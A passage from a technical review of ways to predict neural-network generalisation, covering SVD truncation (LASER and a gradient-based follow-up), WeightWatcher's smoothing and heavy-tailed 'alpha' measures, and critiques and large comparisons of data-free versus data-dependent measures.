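- Truncating the fully connected part of a transformer layer harmed GPT-J in the early layers and helped only from about layer 20 onwards.
- Perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, rose from 4.8 to 5.0 on data of the kind GPT-J had trained on. The removed components had therefore been useful for the original task.
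- Accuracy and loss sometimes moved in opposite directions. On a task of identifying a person's gender from a biography, GPT-J's accuracy rose from 70.9% to 97.5%, but its loss also rose, from 3.86 to 4.20.

The first result suggests that truncating every layer and recording a single number can be misleading as a predictor, because a network could score badly due to one sensitive early layer. Smoothing one layer at a time shows where the accuracy is lost and takes one forward pass per layer. The gender task is a reason to record the smoothed network's loss as well as its accuracy.

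*Compress to Impress* (Sreeram, Maalouf and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up to LASER, reduces the computation needed for the search. LASER tests every candidate matrix at nine degrees of truncation. Sreeram and colleagues compute how the loss responds to each singular value and test only the matrices that look most promising. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to W, the derivative with respect to the singular value σᵢ is uᵢᵀGvᵢ, where uᵢ and vᵢ are the corresponding singular vectors. One backward pass over 100 examples gives these derivatives for all matrices. They also cut each matrix into up to 16 blocks of consecutive rows and truncate each block separately.

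The table gives GPT-J's accuracy in percent. The last column uses 100 examples to compute the gradients and the original 20% of the data to choose among the candidates.

| Task | No truncation | LASER | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 13.1 | 24.0 | 24.4 |
| HotPotQA | 19.6 | 19.5 | 19.9 |
| FEVER | 50.2 | 56.2 | 56.0 |
| Bios Gender | 70.9 | 97.5 | 88.4 |
| Bios Profession | 75.6 | 82.1 | 80.5 |
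| TruthfulQA | 54.9 | 55.6 | 56.1 |
| BigBench Epistemic Reasoning | 37.1 | 38.3 | 62.3 |
| BigBench WikidataQA | 51.8 | 65.9 | 66.5 |

On average, the follow-up beats LASER by nearly 2 points with half the computation. A faster version, which also chooses among the candidates on only 100 examples, is 52 times as fast as LASER and about 1 point better. But the whole advantage comes from one task, Epistemic Reasoning. Without it, the version in the table is 1.3 points worse than LASER on average.

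The gain on Epistemic Reasoning also has little to do with gradients or blocks. Plain LASER reached 62.6% on that task when Sreeram and colleagues chose its settings on 100 random examples instead of the first 20% of the data. They explain that the first 20% can be misleading because the data set is small and noisy. Choosing the rank on a small sample can thus change the result by 24 points.

Sreeram and colleagues' gradient rule treats a large negative derivative as a reason to remove a singular value, but by their own formula, a negative derivative means that increasing the singular value would lower the loss. Their ranking still found good matrices on most tasks, perhaps because large gradients of either sign mark matrices that matter to the task. Anyone who reuses the rule should try both signs.

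Cutting a matrix into blocks of consecutive rows is also arbitrary, because reordering a network's hidden units changes which rows each block contains without changing the network's outputs. In a test on RoBERTa, a smaller language model, clustering the rows gave the same accuracy as using consecutive blocks on seven tasks and 0.8 points more on the eighth.

The best truncation settings found by a full search kept on average 63% of the matrix in RoBERTa and 4% in GPT-J, so no single fraction suits both models. Both are old models by the standards of 2026, and Sreeram and colleagues leave full-size models to future work.

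All these gains come from adapting a model to a task, with labelled examples of that task to guide the choice. They do not show whether a model that tolerates truncation generalises better than one that does not.

### SVDSmoothing and SVDSharpness in WeightWatcher

WeightWatcher, Charles Martin's open-source tool for analysing weight matrices, has two functions with similar names, but only one does what this section describes.

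SVDSmoothing applies truncated SVD to the layers of a model. A February 2024 post on Martin's blog, listed by Inoreader, presented the function alongside LASER as a way to treat the layers of language models. The copy of the WeightWatcher README on ecosyste.ms, *The WeightWatcher tool for predicting the accuracy of Deep Neural Networks*, doesn't describe SVDSmoothing, so users should check the code for the rank rule their version applies and set the rank explicitly.

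SVDSharpness changes the weights to remove what the README calls correlation traps. It does not measure the sharpness of the loss. The README compares it to clipping, which limits extreme values. To find a trap, the tool randomly shuffles the entries of a weight matrix and recomputes the singular values. Shuffling destroys any pattern that training built across rows and columns, so the result should look like a random matrix. If one singular value is still far above the largest expected for a random matrix, the cause is usually a few abnormally large entries.

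For example, a 512 × 512 matrix with entries of standard deviation 0.02 should have no singular value much above 0.905 after shuffling. But if one entry equals 2, the largest singular value will be at least 2 however the entries are shuffled, because a matrix's largest singular value is never smaller than its largest entry. According to the README, traps are a sign that a layer has trained badly and may have learned something spurious.

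SVDSmoothing removes small singular values and keeps the large ones, while SVDSharpness targets large values that look accidental. Smoothing would therefore keep a trap, so it would be sensible to look for traps before smoothing. A rank-10 version of a matrix with three traps has only seven components left for what the layer learned.

### Smoothing as a predictor of test accuracy

In September 2020, Martin compared three predictors of generalisation on the public networks from that year's contest on predicting generalisation. They were the organisers' sharpness baseline, training accuracy, and training accuracy after smoothing the weights by truncated SVD. Martin posted the comparison on the contest's forum as charlesmartin14 (2020), in *explain the baseline behavior*. Martin and Mahoney later analysed the contest's networks.

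The networks differ in depth between groups, and within a group mainly in batch size, dropout and weight decay. One set of groups was trained on CIFAR-10 and the other on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. The table gives Kendall's tau within each group. For the two accuracy measures, tau is positive if higher accuracy goes with higher test accuracy. Martin does not state the sign convention for the sharpness baseline but reads its positive values as good performance.

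| Group | Training accuracy | Training accuracy after smoothing | Sharpness baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0xx | −0.11 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| CIFAR-10, 1xx | −0.25 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| CIFAR-10, 2xx | −0.52 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| CIFAR-10, 5xx | 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| CIFAR-10, 6xx | −0.32 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| CIFAR-10, 7xx | −0.60 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| SVHN, 2xx | −0.24 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| SVHN, 6xx | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
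| SVHN, 9xx | −0.73 | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| Average | −0.30 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

Before smoothing, almost all the networks had more than 99% training accuracy, and slightly higher training accuracy tended to go with lower test accuracy. After smoothing, higher training accuracy went with higher test accuracy in every group. Smoothing predicted test accuracy better than sharpness did in four groups and worse in five, so on this evidence they are about equally good.

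The results differed on the contest's own score, which was 7.69 for smoothing, 7.63 for plain training accuracy and 5.46 for sharpness. Smoothing was barely better than plain training accuracy, and sharpness was the worst of the three. The score is based on conditional mutual information, and one of the organisers confirmed in the same thread that it ignores direction, like the similar score described earlier. Someone choosing a network needs to know the direction, so tau within groups is the more useful score here.

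The comparison comes from a forum post, not a finished study, and it has serious weaknesses. Martin labels the smoothed results "svd15" without saying whether 15 is a rank, a percentage or something else, so nobody can repeat the calculation from the post. Martin could also see the test accuracies of these networks while choosing the amount of smoothing, which may have made the results look better than they would on new networks. The contest had about 150 public networks, or roughly 16 to a group. For two unrelated rankings of 16 networks, tau has a standard deviation of about 0.19, so most of the differences between smoothing and sharpness in the table could be due to chance. The post also does not compare either measure with a rule based on the training settings, such as ranking the networks by dropout.

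The first version of Martin and Mahoney's 2021 paper on the same contest announced a new shape measure that depended on data. The revised version dropped it and leaves out measures that need training or test data. Its two new measures come from the weights alone. The revision does not name the dropped measure, define it or report its results. Martin's forum posts on the same networks suggest that it was SVD smoothing, but this is not established. The README still advertises predicting test accuracy "with or without training data", but the measures it documents all come from the weights.

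### What smoothing could add to sharpness

SVD smoothing also disturbs the weights, so one can compare it directly with sharpness. In the invented 512 × 512 layer, keeping only the ten learned components removes a matrix of length about 10.1, more than half the length of the original. Measuring average-case sharpness with noise of standard deviation 0.02 moves the layer's weights about as far, but in a random direction, whereas smoothing subtracts the weakest components of the matrix.

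If the components that truncation removes are pure noise, smoothing might add little information beyond average-case sharpness at the same scale. One can check this by adding a random matrix with the same norm as the removed part to the original weights, then comparing the drop in training accuracy with the drop from smoothing. If the two drops rank the networks in the same order, smoothing adds no information.

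SVD smoothing may help predict generalisation where sharpness alone fails. Neyshabur and colleagues found that sharpness alone tracked test error poorly when they added randomly labelled images to a training set, and in experiments by Staats and colleagues, truncation removed memorised labels. The rank a network needs to keep its accuracy is also a rough measure of its complexity, since a network that needs only rank 10 can be described with far fewer numbers than one that needs rank 200. PAC-Bayes bounds combine sharpness with complexity, so the lowest rank that preserves training accuracy is a plausible measure to combine with sharpness.

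Like uncorrected sharpness, smoothing is affected by some rescalings that leave a network's outputs unchanged. Multiplying a whole layer by a constant doesn't affect which components are kept by a rule based on a fraction or a share, since all the singular values are multiplied by the same factor. But rescaling single units can change which components are kept. Suppose two ReLU units have the incoming weights (3, 0) and (0, 1). Truncating this layer to rank 1 keeps the first unit and deletes the second. Multiplying the second unit's incoming weights by 16 and dividing its outgoing weights by 16 doesn't change the function the network computes, but truncation now keeps the second unit and deletes the first.

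*Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (2026) criticises measures computed from the weights alone for lacking such invariance. Smoothing has the same problem even though its last step uses training data, because the truncation happens before that step. One remedy for ReLU networks is to go through the layers in order before computing any SVD, rescaling each hidden unit's incoming weights to length 1 and multiplying its outgoing weights by their original length. Networks that differ only by such rescaling then receive the same truncation. Whether this also improves the predictions is an open question. The invariance check described earlier for sharpness also works for smoothing, provided that one rescales different units by different factors.

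Few direct tests cover both sharpness and smoothing. The clearest is Martin's forum comparison, which suggests that the two measures may misorder different pairs of networks. In the CIFAR-10 group 2xx, about 12% of pairs were in the wrong order when ranked by smoothing and about 26% when ranked by sharpness. In the SVHN group 9xx, the figures were 27% and 13%. The separate tau values don't show how often both rankings were wrong about the same pair, which determines whether combining the measures would help. A study would need to publish both measures for every network, along with the rule for choosing the truncation rank, the way the convolutions were reshaped into matrices and the size of the perturbation used for sharpness.

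## Measures read from the weights alone

SVD smoothing needs data only to check the accuracy of the smoothed network. Several predictors of generalisation need no data at all, because they use only the singular values of the weights. Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney, who developed the best-known of these predictors, argue that such predictors can rank networks even when nobody has the data. A paper from November 2026 argues that these predictors do not work.

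### Computing the four measures

The four main measures are all computed from the eigenvalues of WᵀW for each weight matrix W. These eigenvalues are the squares of W's singular values. The table shows the measures for an invented layer with eigenvalues 8, 4, 2 and 1, before and after multiplying the weights by 16. Logarithms are to base 10.

| Measure | Value for one layer | Example layer | Same layer, weights × 16 |
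|---|---|---|---|
| Log spectral norm | log of the largest eigenvalue | 0.90 | 3.31 |
| Log Frobenius norm | log of the sum of the eigenvalues | 1.18 | 3.58 |
| Alpha | exponent of a power law fitted to the largest eigenvalues | 1.96 | 1.96 |
| Weighted alpha | alpha times the log of the largest eigenvalue | 1.77 | 6.50 |

A network's score is the average over its layers, because a sum would grow with depth. The norms measure the scale of the weights. Alpha measures only the shape of the spectrum, so multiplying a layer by a constant does not change alpha. For each measure, a smaller value should mean a better network.

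In a power law with exponent alpha, the density of eigenvalues around λ is proportional to λ^(−alpha). A tenfold increase in λ lowers the density by a factor of 100 if alpha is 2 and by a factor of 10,000 if alpha is 4. In Martin and Mahoney's theory, good training builds correlations among the weights at many scales, which produces a slowly falling tail and so a small alpha.

Real spectra follow a power law only above some starting point, so the fit has to choose that point as well:

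1. Sort the eigenvalues and take one of them as the candidate starting point x.
2. Take the n eigenvalues from x upwards and compute alpha = 1 + n/Σ ln(λᵢ/x).
3. Compute the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap between the share of these eigenvalues below any value and the share that the fitted power law predicts.
4. Repeat for the other candidates and keep the starting point with the smallest distance.

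For the example layer with x = 1, the logarithms add up to 4.16, so alpha is 1 + 4/4.16 = 1.96. Some papers omit the leading 1 from the formula, which gives the exponent of the cumulative distribution instead, so results from two programs can differ by exactly 1.

The standard error of the estimate is about (alpha − 1)/√n, where n is the number of eigenvalues in the tail. When n is 50, the error is 0.28 for an alpha of 3 but 1.6 for an alpha of 12. *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks* (Martin, Peng and Mahoney, 2021) describes the fit as very good for alpha between 2 and 4 and imprecise outside that range, especially above it. As with the power-law rule for SVD smoothing, a fit is not very reliable if there are fewer than 50 eigenvalues or no clear best starting point for the tail. The last layer of a ten-class classifier has only ten eigenvalues, so its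 fit is never reliable by this rule.

Martin and Mahoney exclude layers with an alpha of 8 or more from the average, because such a value means the fit is poor or the matrix looks random. This rule can hide the worst layers. A network whose three layers have alphas of 3, 3 and 12 gets an average of 3, while one with 3, 3 and 7 gets 4.3, although by the theory the layer with an alpha of 7 is better trained than the one with 12. Anyone who uses the rule should also report how many layers it removed.

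Weighted alpha depends on how the eigenvalues are normalised. If the largest eigenvalue is below 1, its logarithm is negative, so a larger alpha lowers the score instead of raising it. In most layers of GPT, an early language model from OpenAI, the largest eigenvalue is between 10 and 100. Dividing WᵀW by the matrix's larger dimension, as the theory does, would bring these eigenvalues below 1 and reverse the effect of alpha. Martin and colleagues therefore use the weights as they are, except in convolutional layers, which they rescale to match the others.

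The theory also gives a range of alpha for well-trained layers, but the limits vary between papers. In *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026), a well-regularised layer has an alpha between 2 and 4, a lower value suggests overfitting, and a higher one suggests a nearly random layer. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026), the range for good models extends to 6, so a layer with an alpha of 5 counts as well trained only under the second paper's limits.

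### Published networks

These measures can be useful because people who use published networks often have no data to test them on, and a chatbot may have no obvious test score. Computing them takes one SVD per weight matrix and no passes over data. Researchers already use alpha to decide how heavily to prune each layer of a language model and to set learning rates layer by layer.

Martin and colleagues tested the measures on networks whose accuracies others had already reported. The table gives Kendall's tau between each measure and ImageNet test accuracy for four series of image classifiers. A value of −1 means that networks with a smaller value of the measure always had higher accuracy.

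| Series | Networks | Log Frobenius norm | Log spectral norm | Weighted alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 6 | −0.79 | −0.93 | −0.93 |
| ResNet | 5 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| ResNet-1K | 19 | −0.79 | −0.79 | −0.89 |
| DenseNet | 4 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |

These values are impressive, but most of the series are very small. A score unrelated to accuracy would put four networks in perfect order one time in 24. In the VGG, ResNet and DenseNet series, the shallowest network is the least accurate and the deepest is the most accurate, so depth alone might rank them about as well. The 19 ResNet-1K networks are the best evidence in the table.

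The preprint of the same paper, Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2020), has a supplement with results for 211 networks in 27 groups, each with one architecture and one data set. Its summary table gives a mean tau of about 3.8 for every measure, which cannot be right because tau never exceeds 1, so the averages below come from the values for each group. Here tau compares each measure with test error, so it is expected to be positive.

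| Groups | Log Frobenius norm | Log spectral norm | Weighted alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 groups, ImageNet | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| 14 groups, smaller data sets | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| All 27 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.64 |

Weighted alpha is clearly the best measure on ImageNet and the worst on the smaller data sets. Over all the groups, it does no better than the Frobenius norm, which needs no fitting. A typical group has about eight networks, and with so few, the tau between two unrelated rankings has a standard deviation of 0.29, so the result from a single group is weak evidence.

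The selection of networks also favours the measures. Martin and colleagues removed two networks as outliers after looking at the plots, and dropped one whole series because it showed no trend with the norms. Their summary includes only architectures for which the measures rise with test error. This probably makes the averages too high, though the exclusions are too few to account for most of the correlation.

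*SETOL* (2025), a later account of the theory, makes the stronger claim that alpha and related measures outperform all others studied on public networks, including measures that use data. The 2021 comparison cannot support the claim about measures that use data, because it included only measures computed from the weights.

### When a worse network has smaller norms

Both norms can fail on poorly trained networks. OpenAI trained the original GPT on a deficient data set and later trained GPT2-small, which has the same architecture and number of layers, on more and better data. GPT2-small is the better model, but it has a higher average log spectral norm (2.54 against 1.72) and a higher weighted alpha (9.62 against 7.01). Lower values are supposed to indicate a better model, so ranking the two by either measure would select GPT.

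Martin and colleagues attribute this to what they call scale collapse, in which some layers end up with abnormally small weights. Plain alpha does not depend on scale and ranks the models correctly here. It reaches 12 in some layers of GPT but stays at or below 6 in every layer of GPT2-small. They therefore recommend weighted alpha for ranking well-trained networks and plain alpha for finding poorly trained ones.

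This advice is hard to apply because it requires knowing whether the networks are well trained, which is often what the user wants to find out. Plain alpha is also a weak guide among good networks. Its average is 3.82 for GPT-2 medium, 3.97 for large and 3.81 for extra-large, although the models improve with size.

### The contest networks

The networks from the 2020 contest were a harder test because they vary widely in quality. Martin and Mahoney computed tau between each measure and test accuracy within each group of networks of equal depth. A useful measure should have a negative tau, since smaller values are supposed to indicate higher test accuracy.

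| Group | Layers | Alpha | Log spectral norm | Log Frobenius norm | Weighted alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0xx | 4 | −0.55 | 0.41 | −0.03 | −0.06 |
| CIFAR-10, 1xx | 5 | −0.48 | 0.73 | −0.30 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-10, 2xx | 5 | −0.52 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| CIFAR-10, 5xx | 8 | −0.10 | 0.60 | −0.25 | 0.10 |
| CIFAR-10, 6xx | 8 | −0.32 | 0.59 | −0.10 | −0.04 |
| CIFAR-10, 7xx | 9 | −0.51 | 0.61 | 0.58 | −0.06 |
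| Average | | −0.41 | 0.61 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| SVHN, 2xx | 13 | −0.74 | 0.01 | −0.84 | −0.75 |
| SVHN, 6xx | 7 | −0.25 | 0.36 | −0.05 | −0.14 |
| SVHN, 9xx | 10 | −0.87 | 0.47 | −0.87 | −0.87 |
| SVHN, 10xx | 10 | −0.67 | 0.60 | −0.53 | −0.38 |
| Average | | −0.63 | 0.36 | −0.57 | −0.53 |

Alpha has the expected sign in all ten groups. On average, ranking networks by alpha puts about 70% of pairs in the right order on CIFAR-10 and about 81% on SVHN. The log spectral norm has the wrong sign in every group, so the network with the smallest norm would usually be a bad choice. A heavier tail tends to come with a larger top eigenvalue, which may explain why the two measures move in opposite directions.

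Pooling the four SVHN groups reverses both trends, so that alpha rises with test accuracy and the log spectral norm falls. This is another case of Simpson's paradox. Martin and Mahoney conclude that norms follow large changes such as depth, whereas alpha follows changes in the training settings. *SETOL* similarly recommends the average alpha for a single model when only the regularisation settings differ.

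Martin and Mahoney present weighted alpha as the solution to the paradox because it combines scale and shape. It removes the reversal on SVHN, but on CIFAR-10 its tau is near zero in five of the six groups and 0.70 in the wrong direction in the sixth. Weighted alpha is therefore almost useless for choosing among these networks, although it did best on published ImageNet networks.

Two features of the study weaken the result for alpha. Martin and Mahoney introduced it as a measure of whole networks after a preliminary look at these same networks, and did not test it on new ones. They also did not compare it with the training settings. On SVHN, weight decay varies in every group, and the Frobenius norm, which weight decay reduces directly, does nearly as well as alpha, so both measures may partly reflect how much weight decay each network received. On CIFAR-10, only the first group varies weight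 decay, and there alpha is clearly better than the Frobenius norm, so weight decay cannot be the whole explanation.

### The rescaling argument for weight-only measures

In *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*, Gabryel Mason-Williams, Israel Mason-Williams and Fredrik Dahlqvist reject all such measures. Their only theorem applies the rescaling argument of Dinh and colleagues to norms. Multiplying one layer by b and dividing the next by b multiplies the eigenvalues of the first by b² and divides those of the second by b². A layer's spectral norm, Frobenius norm and weighted alpha can therefore take almost any value without changing the function the network computes. The rescaling leaves alpha unchanged, so the theorem does not cover it.

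Mason-Williams and colleagues add that averaging over layers leads to the same conclusion. This is wrong for the average log norms, because the log of one layer's largest eigenvalue rises by 2 log b and the other's falls by the same amount, so the average stays the same. Weighted alpha does change if the two layers have different exponents. With exponents of 2 and 4 and b = 16, its average over the two layers falls by 2.4, almost as much as the difference between GPT and GPT2-small.

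Rescaling can change alpha too, if it is applied to single units instead of whole layers. Suppose that the incoming weights of four ReLU units are perpendicular vectors with squared lengths of 8, 4, 2 and 1, which gives the eigenvalues in the earlier example. Rescaling each unit's incoming weights to length 1, and its outgoing weights to compensate, leaves the network's function unchanged but makes all four eigenvalues equal, so no finite alpha fits them. Therefore no fixed range of alpha can be necessary for good generalisation. As with sharpness, this leaves open whether alpha ranks the networks that ordinary training produces by how well they generalise.

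### Resetting one layer

Some layers of a trained network can be returned to untrained weights without much harm, and Mason-Williams and colleagues used this to test alpha itself. They trained 100 networks with five hidden layers of 512 ReLU units on MNIST. The networks reached an average test accuracy of 96.8%, and the average alpha of each layer was between 3.8 and 4.8. The researchers then reset one layer at a time, either to its values from before training or to a fresh random draw from the same distribution.

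| Layer reset | Change in accuracy, initial values (points) | Test images with the same prediction as before (%) | Change in accuracy, fresh random values (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −39.9 | 57 | −86.9 |
| 2 | −6.3 | 92 | −86.7 |
| 3 | −1.9 | 96 | −86.6 |
| 4 | −1.4 | 97 | −87.4 |
| 5 | −1.7 | 96 | −87.0 |
| 6 | −7.0 | 91 | −86.8 |

Both kinds of reset scattered alpha over a wide range, mostly far above 6. Many networks with layer 3, 4 or 5 reset to its initial values still had high accuracy, although alpha for that layer was "bad". Some networks with a layer reset to new random values had an alpha of around 5 for that layer but performed at chance. Averaged over the layers, tau between alpha and test accuracy was −0.035. Six other weight-only measures gave the same result.

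They repeated the test on larger networks, drawing new random weights for each layer ten times. Tau between alpha and performance was 0.004 for ResNet34 and −0.022 for a vision transformer, both trained on ImageNet, −0.025 for GPT-2 and −0.089 for GPT-2 Large. In the vision transformer, replacing one query-key-value matrix with random numbers lowered accuracy only from 79.1% to 77.8% on average, while the layer's alpha averaged 18. In ResNet34, 43% of the random draws for the downsampling layers had an alpha between 2 and 6, yet accuracy with those draws averaged 16%, down from 73%.

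These experiments show that a layer with a good alpha can be useless, and that a network can perform well when one of its layers has a bad alpha. This matters when using alpha to judge single layers, for example to decide which ones to prune.

These results are weaker evidence against ranking whole networks by alpha. Every reset layer is a random matrix, whose alpha is largely noise from the fit. In 10,000 untrained 512 × 512 layers, alpha ranged from 3.5 to 57, and about 17% of the layers fell between 2 and 6. A tau near zero between alpha and accuracy was therefore almost inevitable, and it does not show how alpha behaves in trained layers.

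Resetting a layer also preserves the function only approximately. The 1.4-point drop in accuracy is small compared with a fall to chance, but it raises the test error from 3.2% to 4.6%, an increase of almost half. The test loss of the same networks rose by 0.32. A network with a reset layer is therefore usually both worse than the original and higher in average alpha, as the theory predicts. Ordinary training would not produce such a network, because it changes all layers together. None of these experiments uses alpha to rank networks that differ in batch size, dropout or weight decay, which is where it did well on the contest networks.

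### Training with alpha held fixed

Mason-Williams and colleagues avoided the reset by controlling the spectrum during training. They wrote each weight matrix as UΣVᵀ, chose singular values Σ with a given alpha, and trained only the rotations U and V. They trained ten MNIST networks for each of three ranges of alpha (2 to 6, 10 to 12 and 18 to 20). Accuracy did not differ meaningfully between the ranges and was 90.2% in the highest.

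This shows that a network can learn the task without an alpha between 2 and 6, at least on MNIST. But these networks have about three times the test error of ordinary ones, which Mason-Williams and colleagues attribute to the regularising effect of fixed singular values. Because the experiment prevents the spectrum from adapting, it cannot show whether the spectrum that ordinary training produces carries information.

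A related experiment is more convincing because it lets the spectrum change. A network that started with all singular values equal to 1, and had U, Σ and V trained together, reached 97.5% test accuracy, slightly above the ordinary networks, with an average alpha of 34. With the singular values fixed at 1, accuracy was still 95.5%, whereas training only the singular values gave 37.2%. Most of what these networks learned was therefore in the directions of the singular vectors, which alpha ignores.

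Mason-Williams and colleagues suggest that the usual starting weights partly explain why alpha is between 2 and 6 in so many published networks, even though it can be 34 in a good one. They varied the spectrum of the initial weights over 41 levels, with ten random seeds each, and found that a larger initial alpha led to a larger final alpha. Networks with an initial alpha above 6 learned the task, and their alpha moved down towards the usual range, but those that started between 1 and 3 failed to generalise. A very low initial alpha therefore seems to predict poor generalisation, which partly contradicts their conclusion that alpha is unrelated to performance.

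### Whether the eigenvalues follow a power law

Alpha describes a spectrum well only if the tail is close to a power law. Mason-Williams and colleagues pooled the eigenvalues of each layer over their 100 MNIST networks and compared the power law with other distributions. The log-normal, the stretched exponential and a power law with an exponential cut-off all fitted significantly better. For the larger networks, most comparisons were inconclusive. In GPT-2 Large, the comparisons did not distinguish a power law from a log-normal in any of the 145 layers, and they favoured the version with the cut-off in 18.

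This undermines the physical interpretation of alpha more than its use as a score. Martin and Mahoney consider the exact form of the tail less important, and alpha can summarise how slowly a tail falls even if another curve fits better. A power law with an exponential cut-off also has one more parameter than a pure power law, so it can never fit worse. The practical problem is that the fit is unstable. When Mason-Williams and colleagues required at least 50 eigenvalues in the tail of the hidden layers, the relation between initial and final alpha became much clearer, so short tails had distorted many of their earlier values.

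### Responses from the measures' supporters

As of early December 2026, neither Martin nor Mahoney appears to have published a direct reply. Supporters had already stated some of the same reservations as the critics. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, which uses Martin's WeightWatcher tool, notes that an alpha near 2 does not guarantee good generalisation and that very well-trained networks can have layers with a much larger alpha. It describes this as not yet fully understood.

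A month before the criticism appeared, Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues, including Mahoney, proposed a different basis for such measures in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality* (2026). They accept that the existing measures lack a rigorous statistical justification, and they derive a score from the marginal likelihood, the probability that a model assigns to the training data when averaged over its possible weights. If the network fits its training data exactly with the smallest possible last-layer weights, this probability depends only on those weights, apart from terms that are the same for all networks trained on the same data.

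With the regularisation strength set to its best value, the score is a constant plus ½ ln(A/G), where A is the arithmetic mean of the last layer's eigenvalues and G is their geometric mean. A lower score should mean a better network. For the eigenvalues 8, 4, 2 and 1, A is 3.75 and G is 2.83, so the second term is 0.14. This term is zero when all the eigenvalues are equal. Wilson and colleagues report that the score predicts quality well for published ImageNet classifiers and for the Pythia and Qwen3.5 families of language models.

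For eigenvalues that follow a pure power law, the A/G score conflicts with the older rule that a smaller alpha is better. A/G is 1.21 when alpha is 3 and 1.04 when alpha is 5, so the heavier tail scores worse. Real spectra also contain many small eigenvalues, which A/G includes but the power-law fit leaves out. When Wilson and colleagues model the whole spectrum, they find an optimal tail shape, with vision networks underfitting on one side of it and overfitting on the other.

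Multiplying the whole last layer by a constant does not change the new score, but rescaling single units in the layer before does, because the ratio A/G depends on the length of each unit's outgoing weights. The objection from rescaling therefore still applies, and comparisons across architectures or optimisers that scale their units differently could be wrong.

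## Data-dependent and data-free measures in the same experiments

Data-dependent and data-free measures can both fail under rescaling, so we cannot use rescaling to tell whether using the training data improves predictions. That requires computing both kinds of measure on the same networks. Three large comparisons did this with image classifiers: the 2019 study by Jiang and colleagues, the 2020 study by Dziugaite and colleagues, and a public contest in 2020. A fourth covers language models, and a few smaller ones appeared in 2025 and 2026.

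### Forty measures on one collection

Jiang and colleagues computed more than 40 measures on their 2,187 CIFAR-10 classifiers. They trained the whole collection five times and repeated the comparison on SVHN.

They searched for the largest disturbance that keeps the training error at or below 10% and used the inverse of its size as the measure, whereas the usual sharpness calculation fixes the size of the disturbance and measures how much the loss rises. A network whose training error exceeds 10% under small disturbances therefore gets a high value.

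The data-free measures in the table below include the path norm and the product of the layers' largest singular values, both described earlier. They also include the Frobenius measure, which is the number of layers times the geometric mean of their squared Frobenius norms, and the sum of the layers' stable ranks. A layer's stable rank is its squared Frobenius norm divided by the square of its largest singular value. It roughly counts the directions that matter in the layer, much like the rank a network needs to keep working after SVD smoothing. For the earlier example layer, where WᵀW has eigenvalues 8, 4, 2 and 1, the stable rank is 15/8, or about 1.9. It would be 4 if all the eigenvalues were equal.

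The first two number columns are five-run averages on CIFAR-10. In the last column, training stopped at a loss of 0.1 instead of 0.01.

| Measure | Needs data | Pooled tau | Granulated score | Granulated score, SVHN | Granulated score, loss of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive worst-case sharpness | yes | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| Plain worst-case sharpness | yes | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
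| Plain average-case sharpness | yes | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Size of the gradient with respect to the input | yes | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Frobenius measure | no | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Path norm | no | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Stable rank | no | −0.01 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Spectral product | no | −0.56 | −0.49 | −0.40 | −0.36 |

The best measure uses data, but plain sharpness, which also uses data, does no better than the Frobenius measure, which needs only the weights. Correcting sharpness for weight size is not enough by itself, since the adaptive average-case version scored only 0.32 on CIFAR-10. The margin, which also needs data, was a weak predictor. Its granulated score was about 0.12 in magnitude, and its sign differs between two of the paper's tables.

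When training stops earlier, at a loss of 0.1, the ranking changes and the path norm predicts generalisation better than every version of sharpness. The 10% limit is one likely reason. A network that stops at this loss may already misclassify some training images, so how much disturbance it can tolerate depends partly on how well it fits the data.

With 5 points of noise, the noisy oracle described earlier has a pooled tau of 0.45, slightly below the 0.48 of adaptive worst-case sharpness. With 2 points, the oracle's granulated score is 0.49, slightly below the sharpness measure's 0.51. By the earlier conversion, those noise levels correspond to tests on about 36 and 225 held-out images. Adaptive worst-case sharpness, the best of more than 40 measures, therefore orders these networks about as well as a test on a few dozen to a few hundred images. On SVHN it did better, and its granulated score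 slightly exceeded that of the oracle with 1 point of noise (0.50).

### Learning rate, batch size, weight decay and dropout

The scores differ widely between settings, which the averages don't show. The next table groups the CIFAR-10 scores by setting, with only that setting changing in each group. The last column gives the score of the usual rule of thumb for each setting.

| What changes | Adaptive worst-case sharpness | Frobenius measure | Path norm | Stable rank | Rule of thumb |
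|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Learning rate | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.04 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Weight decay | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Dropout | 0.14 | −0.19 | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.97 |
| Type of optimiser | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.37 | −0.06 |
| Depth | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.93 | −0.90 | 0.91 |
| Width | 0.24 | −0.08 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.17 |

Stable rank matches the best sharpness measure on batch size and learning rate and beats it on dropout. The average score over the six settings other than depth is 0.46 for adaptive sharpness and 0.45 for stable rank. On SVHN, the averages are 0.44 and 0.43. So among networks of equal depth, a measure that used the training data predicted generalisation almost no better than one that used only the singular values of the weights. Jiang and colleagues did not draw this conclusion, because stable rank's failure on depth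 greatly lowers its overall scores.

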